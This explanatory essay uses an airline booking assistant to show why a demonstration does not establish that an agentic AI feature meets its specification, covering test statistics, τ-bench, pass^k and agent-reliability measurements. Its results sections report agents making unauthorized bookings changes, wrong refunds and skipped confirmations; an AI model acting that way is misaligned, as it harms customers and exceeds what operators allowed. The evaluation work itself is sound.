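# Why an AI feature that works in a demo may not behave only as specified

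## What a demonstration shows and what a specification requires

An agentic feature is a product function in which a language model talks to users and acts through software tools. A customer types a request in ordinary words, and the feature answers, looks things up and, when the request calls for it, changes a booking or issues a refund. The company deploying the feature (the operator) usually demonstrates it to colleagues or buyers first. Somebody types a dozen requests, and the feature handles all of them. The operator then releases it to people who phrase things differently, change their minds, leave details out or try to misuse it. How well the demonstration predicts the feature's behavior after release depends on what the demonstration established and what the operator required of the feature.

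### An airline's booking assistant

Take an assistant on an airline's website. The model behind it can call five tools: one searches for flights, one reads a booking, and the other three change a booking, cancel it and refund it. The first two only read data. The last three are state-changing actions, meaning that they alter something in the world. The airline has also written a policy for the assistant to follow. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, wrote such a policy for an imaginary airline, and these rules are a shortened version of theirs:

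- Before any state-changing action, the assistant lists the details and waits for an explicit yes.
- It may not change a basic economy ticket. It may change other tickets, but not their origin or destination.
- It may cancel any booking within 24 hours of purchase, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. After 24 hours it may still cancel business tickets, but other tickets only if the customer bought insurance and the reason is one that the insurance covers.
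- It may cancel only a whole trip, and only if the customer has not flown any part of it.
- Refunds go to the original payment method.
- It gives no information that did not come from the user or the tools, and it refuses requests that break the policy.

### One conversation, part by part

A model on its own does very little. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it as a learned function from a context to an output, where the context is everything the model receives in one call.

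*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the model "a machine for continuing text". The model cannot itself open the airline's database or send money. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the context, runs the tool calls that do these things, and returns the results.

Every context begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. For the airline, it contains the policy, the current time and a line about the assistant's role. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the software also inserts the tool descriptions into the system message as text. The model therefore receives the policy, the list of tools and the customer's messages as parts of one long text.

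Suppose a customer, Mia, wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, as in a sample conversation in Yao and colleagues' paper. The harness adds her message to the context and calls the model. The model can output a reply to Mia or a tool call, which is structured text with a tool's name and the values to pass to it. Here it outputs a call to read her booking. Nothing happens in the airline's systems until the harness runs the lookup. The harness then has to add the result to the context and call the model again.

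The result shows a basic economy ticket that Mia bought at 18:00 the day before. It is now 15:00. The model has to combine two rules. The assistant may not change this ticket, but it may cancel it because only 21 hours have passed since the purchase. The model then writes a message explaining this and offering to cancel and refund the ticket so that Mia can book again. She agrees. The model produces a call to cancel and then a call to refund, the harness runs both, and the model confirms the result in a last message.

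That came out right because the harness supplied the correct time, the lookup tool supplied the correct record, the policy supplied the rules, and the model checked that 21 is less than 24. Only the model made that check, so the cancellation tool would have run just the same if Mia had written ten hours later. Yao and colleagues' policy includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent", where the API is the software interface through which the agent reaches the database. Their tools do check some other things, such as whether a payment method exists in the customer's profile. Somebody watching the conversation could not tell which rules the software enforces and which depend on the model alone.

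OpenAI's guide describes a strict mode that makes a tool call match its declared form. This prevents a call with a missing booking number, but not a well-formed request to cancel a ticket that the policy protects. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) calls software a harness only if it has at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, and classifies a system without one as a demo without guarantee.

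Long conversations can also trigger compaction, which shortens the context. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, checks the context's length after each tool result and compacts it before the next call if it exceeds a threshold. This might abbreviate a condition that Mia mentioned at the start. A five-minute demonstration will probably be too short to trigger compaction.

### The two claims

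A demonstration shows that a feature behaved correctly on some inputs, while a specification covers everything the feature must do, may do and must not do on every input.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let X be the set of all situations the assistant can meet, which means every message a user might send combined with every state of the airline's records. For a situation x, let R(x) be the set of runs the assistant could produce, where a run is the full record of the situation, the messages and the tool calls. Let S be the set of runs that the specification accepts. Then:

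- Demonstration: for each x in a small set D of chosen situations, one run from R(x) fell in S.
- Specification: for every x in X, all of R(x) lies in S.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat the properties of ordinary programs the same way. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to that set.

The demonstration therefore covers only D, not all of X, and only one run of each situation in D. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) made the first of these points about testing in general, writing that it can be very effective at showing that bugs are present but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A thousand correct refunds do not show that the specification is true, because refunding a single stranger's ticket would make it false.

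It's fair to object that this standard is too high, since airlines employ human staff who also make mistakes. An operator may decide to tolerate one wrong refund in ten thousand, and a well-chosen set of tests can support the claim that errors are that rare (how strongly is a question about measured reliability). But this weaker claim is still about future customers, and a handful of requests that the operator picked in advance is poor evidence about them.

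### Doing what it should, and nothing else

The specification requires the assistant to give every customer the change, cancellation or refund they are entitled to, and to do nothing else. It must not refund anyone who has no right to a refund, change a booking without the customer's confirmation, or promise anything the airline has not authorised.

Computer science has a formal version of this split. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. Under Alpern and Schneider's formal definitions, a run that breaks a safety property has an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, any partial run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property,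 so dividing a specification this way leaves nothing out.

The distinction between safety and liveness doesn't fit the assistant exactly. If the airline requires a refund before the conversation ends, a missed refund is an identifiable violation that can't be repaired, so the requirement becomes a safety property. For practical purposes, it is enough to separate completion (finishing the task) from compliance (breaking no rule along the way).

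An assistant can meet a safety property, such as never issuing a wrong refund, without meeting a liveness property, such as eventually refunding every valid claim, and vice versa. An assistant that refuses every request never issues a wrong refund. *Safety and Liveness Properties*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, explains that safety properties need liveness properties beside them because doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property. An assistant that refunds everyone who asks will refund every valid claim, but it will also refund the invalid ones.

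The more awkward failures look like successes. Suppose the assistant cancels Mia's ticket and refunds her without waiting for her to confirm. She wanted the cancellation, and the airline's records end up correct, but the assistant broke the first rule in the policy. Yao and colleagues score a run mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one, and they acknowledge that a run can pass this check even if the agent skipped the confirmation.

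Demonstrations are much better suited to the first half, because the audience can see a refund arrive. The second half consists of things that do not happen, and to judge it the audience would need to know everything the assistant could have done. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly describes security as helping to ensure that "only authorized system behaviors and outcomes occur", and treats security as an emergent property of a system. On that view, an operator cannot determine whether the second half is met by examining the model alone.

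### The menu-driven bot

Older customer-service bots had a narrower version of this problem. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes rule-based chatbots that use decision trees or a keyword database to trigger preset, limited responses. An airline could build its assistant that way, with buttons for "change", "cancel" and "refund" that each lead to further buttons.

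Say the bot shows four screens in a row with five options on each, which makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 paths. The right answer also depends on the booking, which can be in one of three fare classes, inside or outside 24 hours, insured or not, and cancelled by the airline or not. Those 24 combinations bring the total to 625 × 24 = 15,000 cases. If the bot's code takes account of nothing else, a test program can run all of them, and an employee can read every reply the bot can give. Dijkstra's warning has an exception here. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay, points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying all of them proves it correct.

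A language model's possible inputs are also finite, because its context has a maximum length, but there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible messages of 20 pieces. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even the meaningful ones far exceed what any test program could cover. The same is true of the replies, which the model composes piece by piece instead of picking from a list.

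This does not make the menu bot a better product. It can give a correct answer to a question the customer did not ask, and it cannot help a customer whose problem is not on any button. The operator pays for the model because it can handle requests that nobody wrote a button for, but this also means there is no fixed list of requests and answers to check.

### A narrow purpose does not make a narrow system

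A booking assistant's off-topic replies matter too, even if its system prompt says "help only with flight bookings". That sentence is part of the model's context and makes such replies less likely, often much less likely. But the model can still produce any text it could have produced without the instruction, including a poem, a legal opinion or an offer of half-price flights. The menu bot, by contrast, can offer half-price flights only if somebody has typed that offer into it.

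A tool can also permit more than the developer intends. The airline means the assistant to cancel only the booking of the customer in the conversation. But if the cancellation tool accepts any booking number, it can cancel any booking in the database, and no instruction in the prompt changes that. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the software already knows. For example, if the order is already known, the refund tool should not take an order number from the model, and ordinary code should supply it instead. This narrows what the tool can do.

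### Where the gap comes from

Four different things can separate a good demonstration from a feature that meets its specification, and they call for different remedies.

The most familiar gap is untested input. Nobody at the demonstration asked about a return trip with the outbound flight already flown, wrote half in Spanish, or asked for a change and a refund in the same message. Some untested inputs differ from the tested ones in substance, and others only in wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts coping with rewording as part of robustness, and gives the example of a system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

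Results can also vary when the input stays the same. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually draws one at random, so two customers with identical tickets and messages can get different treatment. Rabanser and colleagues call the absence of such variation "consistency" and distinguish it from robustness. More varied test questions will not reveal this problem if the operator asks each question only once.

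Unclear instructions cause a different problem because they don't determine exactly what belongs in the set S. Suppose Mia has two bookings and writes "cancel my flight". Or suppose the policy allows cancellation "within 24 hours of purchase", and she bought her ticket last week but paid for an upgrade this morning. Two careful employees could disagree about the right action, and testing can't settle the question until someone decides what the airline wants. Tests tend to leave such cases out. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their simulated customers until each task had only one possible outcome, which makes scoring objective but also removes the ambiguity.

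The last source is authority that the task does not need, such as a refund tool that accepts any amount when the airline only refunds the price paid. This extra authority increases the harm a mistake can do, though it does not make the model more likely to go wrong. Its effect does not show in a demonstration where nothing goes wrong.

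## What passed tests and repeated runs establish

Tests can estimate two of these gaps: how often the assistant fails on inputs nobody tried, and how much its behavior varies on the same input. How reliable these estimates are depends on how many test conversations the operator runs, how it picks them, and whether it repeats each one.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the airline runs n test conversations and the assistant gets all of them right. Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the share of customer conversations that the assistant would get wrong. If each test is an independent random draw from the conversations customers will have, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

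(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen tests, this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | about 2,210 |
| 20 | 13.9% | about 1,390 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
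| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1 |

The limit is the worst rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, and the true rate may be far lower. But even an unreliable assistant can easily produce a short clean record. An assistant that fails one customer in twenty has a 54% chance of handling a dozen requests without a mistake. With 10,000 conversations a day, it would fail about 500 customers.

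An operator that tolerates one wrong refund in ten thousand conversations needs about 30,000 passed tests to support the claim that its assistant stays within that rate. A single failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 1% to 1.6% for 300 tests. Developers will usually fix the fault and rerun the same 300 conversations. A perfect second run doesn't bring the limit back to 1%, because the developers have now adapted the assistant to those conversations.

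### Very low failure rates

Some failures are so serious that one in ten thousand is too many. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues cite this target as a model of how engineers match reliability to the consequences of failure. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

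Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish failure rates this low in any practical amount of time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by considering what a record without failures predicts. If nothing else is known about a program that has run for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Likewise, if an AI feature has passed 3,000 tests and nothing else is known about it, the odds are roughly even that it will fail at least once in the next 3,000 conversations, a number the airline would handle by midday.

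For most of a booking assistant's mistakes, 3,000 or 30,000 passed tests can probably show that the rate is low enough. But an airline might require that the assistant expose another passenger's records in fewer than one in ten million conversations. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million passed tests, so the airline would need other evidence, such as an argument from how the software is built.

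### What a demonstration gets wrong

The table assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conversations, but the person giving a demonstration picks requests that are clear, typical and often already known to work. Suppose 5% of real customers have already flown part of their trip, and none of the 300 test conversations includes such a customer. The 1% limit then applies only to the other 95%. The assistant could fail every customer who has already flown part of their trip, and the test results would be the same.

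Even a careful operator has trouble drawing the right sample. Engineers traditionally define software reliability as the probability of running without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this requires an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of demand occurs, and that a language-model agent has no fixed profile. An airline is better placed than most because it can sample from years of customer-service transcripts, but these contain only what people wrote to human staff or to the old menu bot.

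The tests must also be independent. A developer can turn ten requests into 300 by rewording each of them thirty times. If all the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that of ten tests, for which the upper limit is 26%. Similarly, rerunning the same conversation shows how much its results vary but provides almost no evidence about other conversations.

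If a developer edits the system prompt until all 20 test conversations pass, the clean record is guaranteed, so it puts no limit on the failure rate for new conversations. This happens in research too, sometimes by accident. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that compares agents on public tests, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's harness had included examples from the test set in its instructions (Princeton HAL, *TAU-bench Airline*). The usual remedy is to test once on conversations the developers haven't seen.

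Finally, test results apply only to the system that was tested. Rabanser and colleagues note that providers update their models frequently, that each update can change reliability in ways that accuracy does not capture, and that even a small change to a prompt can alter an agent's behavior. If an operator's assistant passed 3,000 tests in March and the operator switched to a new model in April, then strictly the assistant it now runs has passed no tests. Most operators would reasonably expect the new model to behave much like the old one, but they would be relying on their judgment of the model, because the earlier tests do not show this.

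### How τ-bench tests an airline assistant

Employees can't play the customer in thousands of conversations, so developers automate them. τ-bench, whose airline policy supplied the rules for Mia's booking, is widely used for this. Yao and colleagues built two test environments, an airline with 50 tasks and an online shop with 115. The airline's database holds 500 invented customers, 300 invented flights and 2,000 invented reservations.

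Each task begins with a hidden instruction to a second language model, which plays the customer. The instruction describes who the customer is, what they want, and what they will accept if they can't have it. For example, one shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and would choose whichever saves more money if only one is possible. The same shopper is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The assistant receives the policy, the tools and the customer's messages, but not the hidden instruction. The customer sees the assistant's messages but not its tool calls.

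The conversation runs until the simulated customer ends it or the assistant has taken 30 actions. The scoring program then compares the final database with the expected one and searches the assistant's messages for any facts the customer asked for, such as the amount of a refund. The run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The wording and order of the conversation do not affect the score.

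Testing with a simulated customer is cheap. Using 2024 models, Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per shop task for the assistant and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so 3,000 conversations would have cost about $1,800. Writing 3,000 different tasks with a correct answer for each is much harder. Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench.

The simulated customer is also a source of error, because it can forget part of its instruction or agree to something without checking it. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers do this too and that a good assistant should cope. That seems right for forgetfulness, but it is less convincing when the simulated customer strays so far from its instruction that its requests no longer match the expected database. The assistant can then do everything correctly and still score 0.

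A model can also pass a test without relying on the policy it was given. Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the system prompt and ran the tests again. On the shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Most of its successes apparently came from using the tools in a common-sense way, so passing a shop task was weak evidence that the model was following the shop's rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. An operator that wants to test compliance needs cases in which common sense and the policy lead to different actions.

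### Why an average hides the pattern

Two very different assistants can both have an average success rate of 90%. An erratic assistant succeeds on each task 90% of the time, while a predictable one always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

To distinguish between them, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%, for the erratic assistant but still 90% for the predictable one, because it succeeds at the same nine tasks in ten every time.

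Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs of a task by taking every possible choice of k runs and finding the fraction in which all k succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The estimate of pass^5 is zero, since one of the five runs failed. Simply raising the observed success rate to the power k gives estimates that are too high on average when n is small. In this example, squaring 80% would give 64% for pass^2.

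Programmers more often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure suits a coding tool that can try ten solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but it is poorly suited to a refund assistant, because the airline can't issue ten refunds and then choose the correct one.

Pass^k shows how a feature's failures are distributed, not how many people it fails. The erratic and the predictable assistant each fail 1,000 of 10,000 customers a day, but the operator can do more about the predictable one's failures. If it always fails on trips with a part-flown ticket, the operator can find that out, send those customers to an employee, and keep the assistant for everyone else. The operator can't do this with the erratic assistant, and a developer who tries to reproduce a customer's complaint will see the assistant succeed nine times in ten. Customers may still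 not prefer the predictable assistant, because the same group gets the wrong answer every time, even if they try again.

Demonstrations are worst at exposing predictable failures, because a presenter who has learned which requests cause them can avoid those requests. An assistant that fails erratically has only a 35% chance of getting through ten requests without a failure, so an audience may well see one.

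Real models fall in between. In the original 2024 results, now outdated, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded on 61% of the tasks and always failed the rest. The model must have nearly always succeeded on some tasks, while its results on many others varied from run to run. Some of this variation arose because the simulated customer phrases its messages differently each time.

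### Measuring more than success

Rabanser and colleagues conducted the broadest study so far of how agents behave across repeated and altered runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tests used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that other researchers had verified and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

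They ran every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable next piece of text instead of drawing one at random. This setting doesn't guarantee identical runs, because the rounding of numbers and the mix of other requests on the server can change which piece is most probable, and one changed piece can redirect the rest of the conversation.

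The researchers then altered the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They made tool calls fail at random, with timeouts, server errors and truncated results. They also changed the format of the data without changing its meaning, for example by writing 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100.

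They group the results into four dimensions, each with scores from 0 to 1.

**Consistency** measures how similar repeated runs are. The outcome score is the average of (2s − 1)^2 over tasks, where s is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Two other scores compare the actions in each pair of runs, one by how often each type of action occurs and the other by the order of the actions. Another score measures how much cost and time vary. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally.

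**Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If an assistant succeeds on 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones, its score for rewording is 0.9. The researchers average the scores for rewording, tool faults and changed formats.

**Predictability** is whether the model's stated confidence matches its results. The main score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)^2, where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Two components are also reported. Calibration is whether, for example, tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

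**Safety** is 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations). A language model checks the record of each run for violations such as a wrong refund amount, an unauthorized change, or access to an account without an identity check. It rates the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1).

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The score is not a probability, so a reliability of 0.89 does not mean that the assistant handles 89% of conversations correctly or that 89% of repeated runs agree.

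### What the researchers found

Outcome consistency was modest for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They varied less in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Order matters to an airline because its policy requires confirmation before cancellation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs can differ more.

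Rewording caused more trouble than broken tools. Several models lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when the same question was asked in casual language, but most of the leading models lost very little on the airline tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the airline's tools, which allow so few actions that a slight misreading often ends in the same tool call, whereas a misread research question can start an entirely different search. This is encouraging for a narrow booking assistant, but the researchers required their rewordings to keep all the information, and real customers may leave some out.

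The good results with broken tools deserve some caution. The researchers describe a fault rate of 20%, but according to the pseudocode in their appendix, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees an error. The agent therefore sees a fault in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls per conversation would see at least one fault in about a fifth of its conversations. A high score on this test shows that agents cope with occasional faults, but it is little evidence of how they would perform when the booking system fails constantly.

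For most models, keeping only the airline runs where the model stated high confidence improved accuracy no more than keeping a random selection would have. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. An operator therefore couldn't rely on most models' stated confidence to decide when to let the assistant act and when to pass the customer to an employee. The researchers also asked for the confidence after the task was over, which is too late to stop a wrong refund, though a reliable score could still help an employee choose which conversations to review.

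Safety improved most clearly. Newer models broke the rules much less often, and each provider's most capable model complied best. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on the airline tasks.

### Reading the current scores

HAL publishes each model's results on a dashboard. The figures below are for the verified airline tasks as of June 2026 and come from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 models, GPT-5.2 tenth and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, fourteenth. Models released after May 2026 are not among the 15 and may do better.

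| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

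These are small samples. The percentages fit 78 runs per model, which would mean three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than the five the paper describes. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 runs and had a violation in five, while GPT-5.2 succeeded in 47 and had a violation in four. A difference of one run in 78 doesn't show that the newer model follows rules less well, but there is also no sign that its 19 extra points of accuracy brought better compliance.

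The outcome scores also show how the failures were distributed. With three runs per task, GPT-5.5's consistency of 0.829 means it had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. Given its 62 successes, it must have succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks, for a pass^3 of about 70%, roughly ten points below its average success rate. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 12 or 13 tasks, or about half.

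Claude 3 Haiku's consistency of 0.761 is not far behind, but most of that consistency comes from repeated failure. It failed every run of at least 16 tasks. Its perfect robustness scores have a similar explanation, since a model that succeeds in one run out of five has little accuracy to lose. An operator who compares products only on "robustness" or "consistency" could choose one that consistently fails.

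GPT-5.5's perfect score for rewording means that it did at least as well in total on the reworded tasks as on the originals. Results on individual tasks may still have differed between the two versions, because a task that started succeeding can offset another that started failing.

Five violations in 78 runs is a rate of 6.4%, and with so few runs the 95% upper limit is 13%. At those rates, an airline with 10,000 similar conversations a day would have about 640 violations a day, and possibly as many as 1,300. These numbers are not a forecast for any real airline, because the test tasks are harder than most customer requests and the three runs of each task are not independent. The average severity of violations was above 0.5 for both GPT models, which is possible only if each model had at least one violation in the highest class.

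### Will better models close the gap by themselves?

Many people in the industry would reply that these problems are temporary. A model that is right every time is also consistent, robust and justified in full confidence, so on this view reliability is not a separate problem, and operators only need to wait for better models.

Rabanser and colleagues think the argument holds for a perfect model but not for existing ones. Below 100% accuracy, two models with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways, as the erratic and the predictable assistant do. They also found that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton HAL's *Agent* lists GPT-5.5's consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks.

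Part of this slow growth follows from how the researchers define consistency. A model that fails every task in every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. As it begins to succeed in some runs, the score falls, reaches its lowest point when every task succeeds in half the runs, and then rises. A model can therefore become much more useful to an airline while its consistency score stays the same. The researchers designed the measures so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise them, which makes sense for studying how agents fail. But this also makes "reliability lags accuracy" weaker evidence against waiting for better models than it first appears. The pass^k metric doesn't have this problem, since it gives no credit for consistent failure.

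The measurements have other weaknesses, most of which the researchers list themselves. They used two sets of tasks and a single harness for each, and a different harness could change the results. They ran the models at temperature zero where they could, which probably makes them look more consistent than they would be in a product that uses a higher setting. GPT-4o judged the violations, and it can miss real ones or report false ones. The researchers instructed it to flag a cancellation only if the customer neither requested nor confirmed it, so a run that cancels on request but skips the confirmation can pass both this check and the database comparison.

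Readers found a mistake in how an early draft of the paper calculated outcome consistency, and the researchers corrected it. *New Paper*, a post about the draft by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for this score. That range predates the correction, so it is not comparable with the dashboard figures above. The corrected formula still overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it will average 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because a few runs often have the same result by chance.

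Despite these faults, the evidence still shows that the same model, given the same task, often succeeds once and fails the next time. The faults do make it hard to say how fast the problem is shrinking. In the same post, Rabanser and colleagues list reasons they could be wrong, including that a straight line through their results reaches 100% reliability in about three years. They doubt progress will follow that line because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

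In the compliance scores, rule violations fell tenfold in about two years, from 50 of 78 runs for Claude 3 Haiku to five for GPT-5.5. If they fell tenfold again in the next two years, the best models of 2028 would break a rule in about 0.6% of such conversations, or 64 a day for the airline. This estimate compares a small, cheap model with a flagship and relies on only five violations by GPT-5.5, so the real pace could easily be twice or half that. It still suggests that waiting for better models is not foolish, though it is slow for anyone releasing a product now.

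How reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues say an agent with 90% success can be a useful assistant to an employee who reviews its output, yet be unacceptable on its own. For high-stakes autonomous work, they say reliability stops being a separate concern somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. At 10,000 conversations a day, that range runs from ten failures a day to one every ten days. They do not think agents built on language models are on track to reach that level.

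A better model would lower the airline's failure rate, but the airline would still have to measure the improvement. Even a perfect score on all 26 verified tasks would only put an upper limit of 11% on the failure rate, and only if those tasks were a random sample of real conversations. To show that the new model fails less than once in a thousand conversations, the airline would need about 3,000 new conversations, and another 3,000 after the next update.

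## Edge cases and unexpected user behaviour

No matter how many conversations an operator tests, customers will bring situations it did not test. An edge case is a legitimate but rare input or combination of circumstances that the designers did not test. Suppose a customer, Omar, bought an economy return ticket at eight last night and flew out this morning, and the airline has just cancelled his flight home. He asks the assistant to cancel and refund the booking. Two of the airline's rules support his request, because he bought the ticket less than 24 hours ago and the airline cancelled a flight. But the assistant is not allowed to cancel a trip that the customer has partly flown, so it has to refuse.

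Omar's request is an edge case, and it is difficult for the operator because nobody has tested it. The request has only one sensible reading, so the assistant doesn't need to ask what he means. It also isn't an attack, because Omar honestly wants something he believes he is owed. An edge case is a situation rather than a mistake by the assistant, which may well handle it correctly.

### How ordinary circumstances multiply

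Omar's case is a rare combination of three common circumstances: he has just bought a ticket, he is halfway through a trip, and his flight was cancelled. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of attributes that matter. The right treatment of a customer might depend on eight: the fare, the time since purchase, the progress of the trip, any changes by the airline, the insurance, the payment method, the number of travelers and the language. If each attribute has five possible values, there are 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. An airline with 10,000 conversations a day would need about 39 days to encounter them all, even if no combination came up twice.

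Some of these combinations are more common than others. Suppose 90% of customers have the usual value for any given attribute, and the attributes are independent. Then only 43% of customers (0.9^8) have the usual value for all eight. Another 38% are unusual in one respect, 15% in two, and 4% in three or more. That 4% is about 380 people a day, even though each of their situations is rare.

Pairwise testing is a standard way for software testers to cut the number of tests. Every value of each attribute appears in at least one test with every value of each other attribute. This catches any fault that depends on one value or a pair of values, and testers hope that most faults are of this sort. Eight attributes with five values each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 700 combinations to cover. This takes at least 25 tests, because any two attributes already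 need that many, and in practice a few dozen are enough. With 40 tests, the operator would run about one in ten thousand of the possible combinations of all eight attributes.

Pairwise testing can miss faults that need three particular values. There are 7,000 combinations of three values, and 40 tests can cover at most 2,240 of them, so at least two-thirds go untested. Omar's case is one of these combinations. An assistant might correctly refuse to cancel a half-flown trip that was bought yesterday, or a half-flown trip that the airline then disrupted, but wrongly approve the cancellation when both reasons apply. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 tests.

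Pairwise testing also suits conventional programs better than language models. In most programs, a faulty pair of values causes the same failure every time, so one test exposes it. An assistant whose results vary from run to run needs several attempts at each test. The method also covers only the attributes on the tester's list, and it selects combinations for variety without regard to how common they are. The share of pairwise tests that an assistant passes therefore does not estimate the share of customers it will serve correctly.

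Each combination also needs a correct answer to test against, and writing these by hand is slow. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, generates them automatically. Its new test environment is technical support for a phone company. The researchers wrote 15 groups of small faults, such as airplane mode being on. Each fault has code to create it, code to fix it and code to check that the phone works again. A program builds a task by taking at most one fault from each group, then confirms that the combined fixes solve the task and that it remains unsolved until all of them have run. This produced 2,285 tasks, and the researchers selected a balanced set of 114.

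This works because each phone fault has the same fix whether or not other faults are present. But airline rules override one another. For example, neither of Omar's reasons for cancelling counts once he has flown his outbound leg. A generator for the airline would therefore need a program that applies the whole policy correctly to every combination.

### Estimating what the log does not contain

An operator with a log of real requests can estimate how often customers will bring something new, without knowing what it will be. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose an employee sorts 5,000 logged requests into kinds, and 400 of the kinds contain exactly one request. The Good–Turing estimate is:

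chance that the next request is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of requests = 400 ÷ 5,000 = 8%

This works because any request in the log can be treated as the next one to arrive. It is of a new kind only if none of the other 4,999 requests is of the same kind, which is true of 400 of the 5,000.

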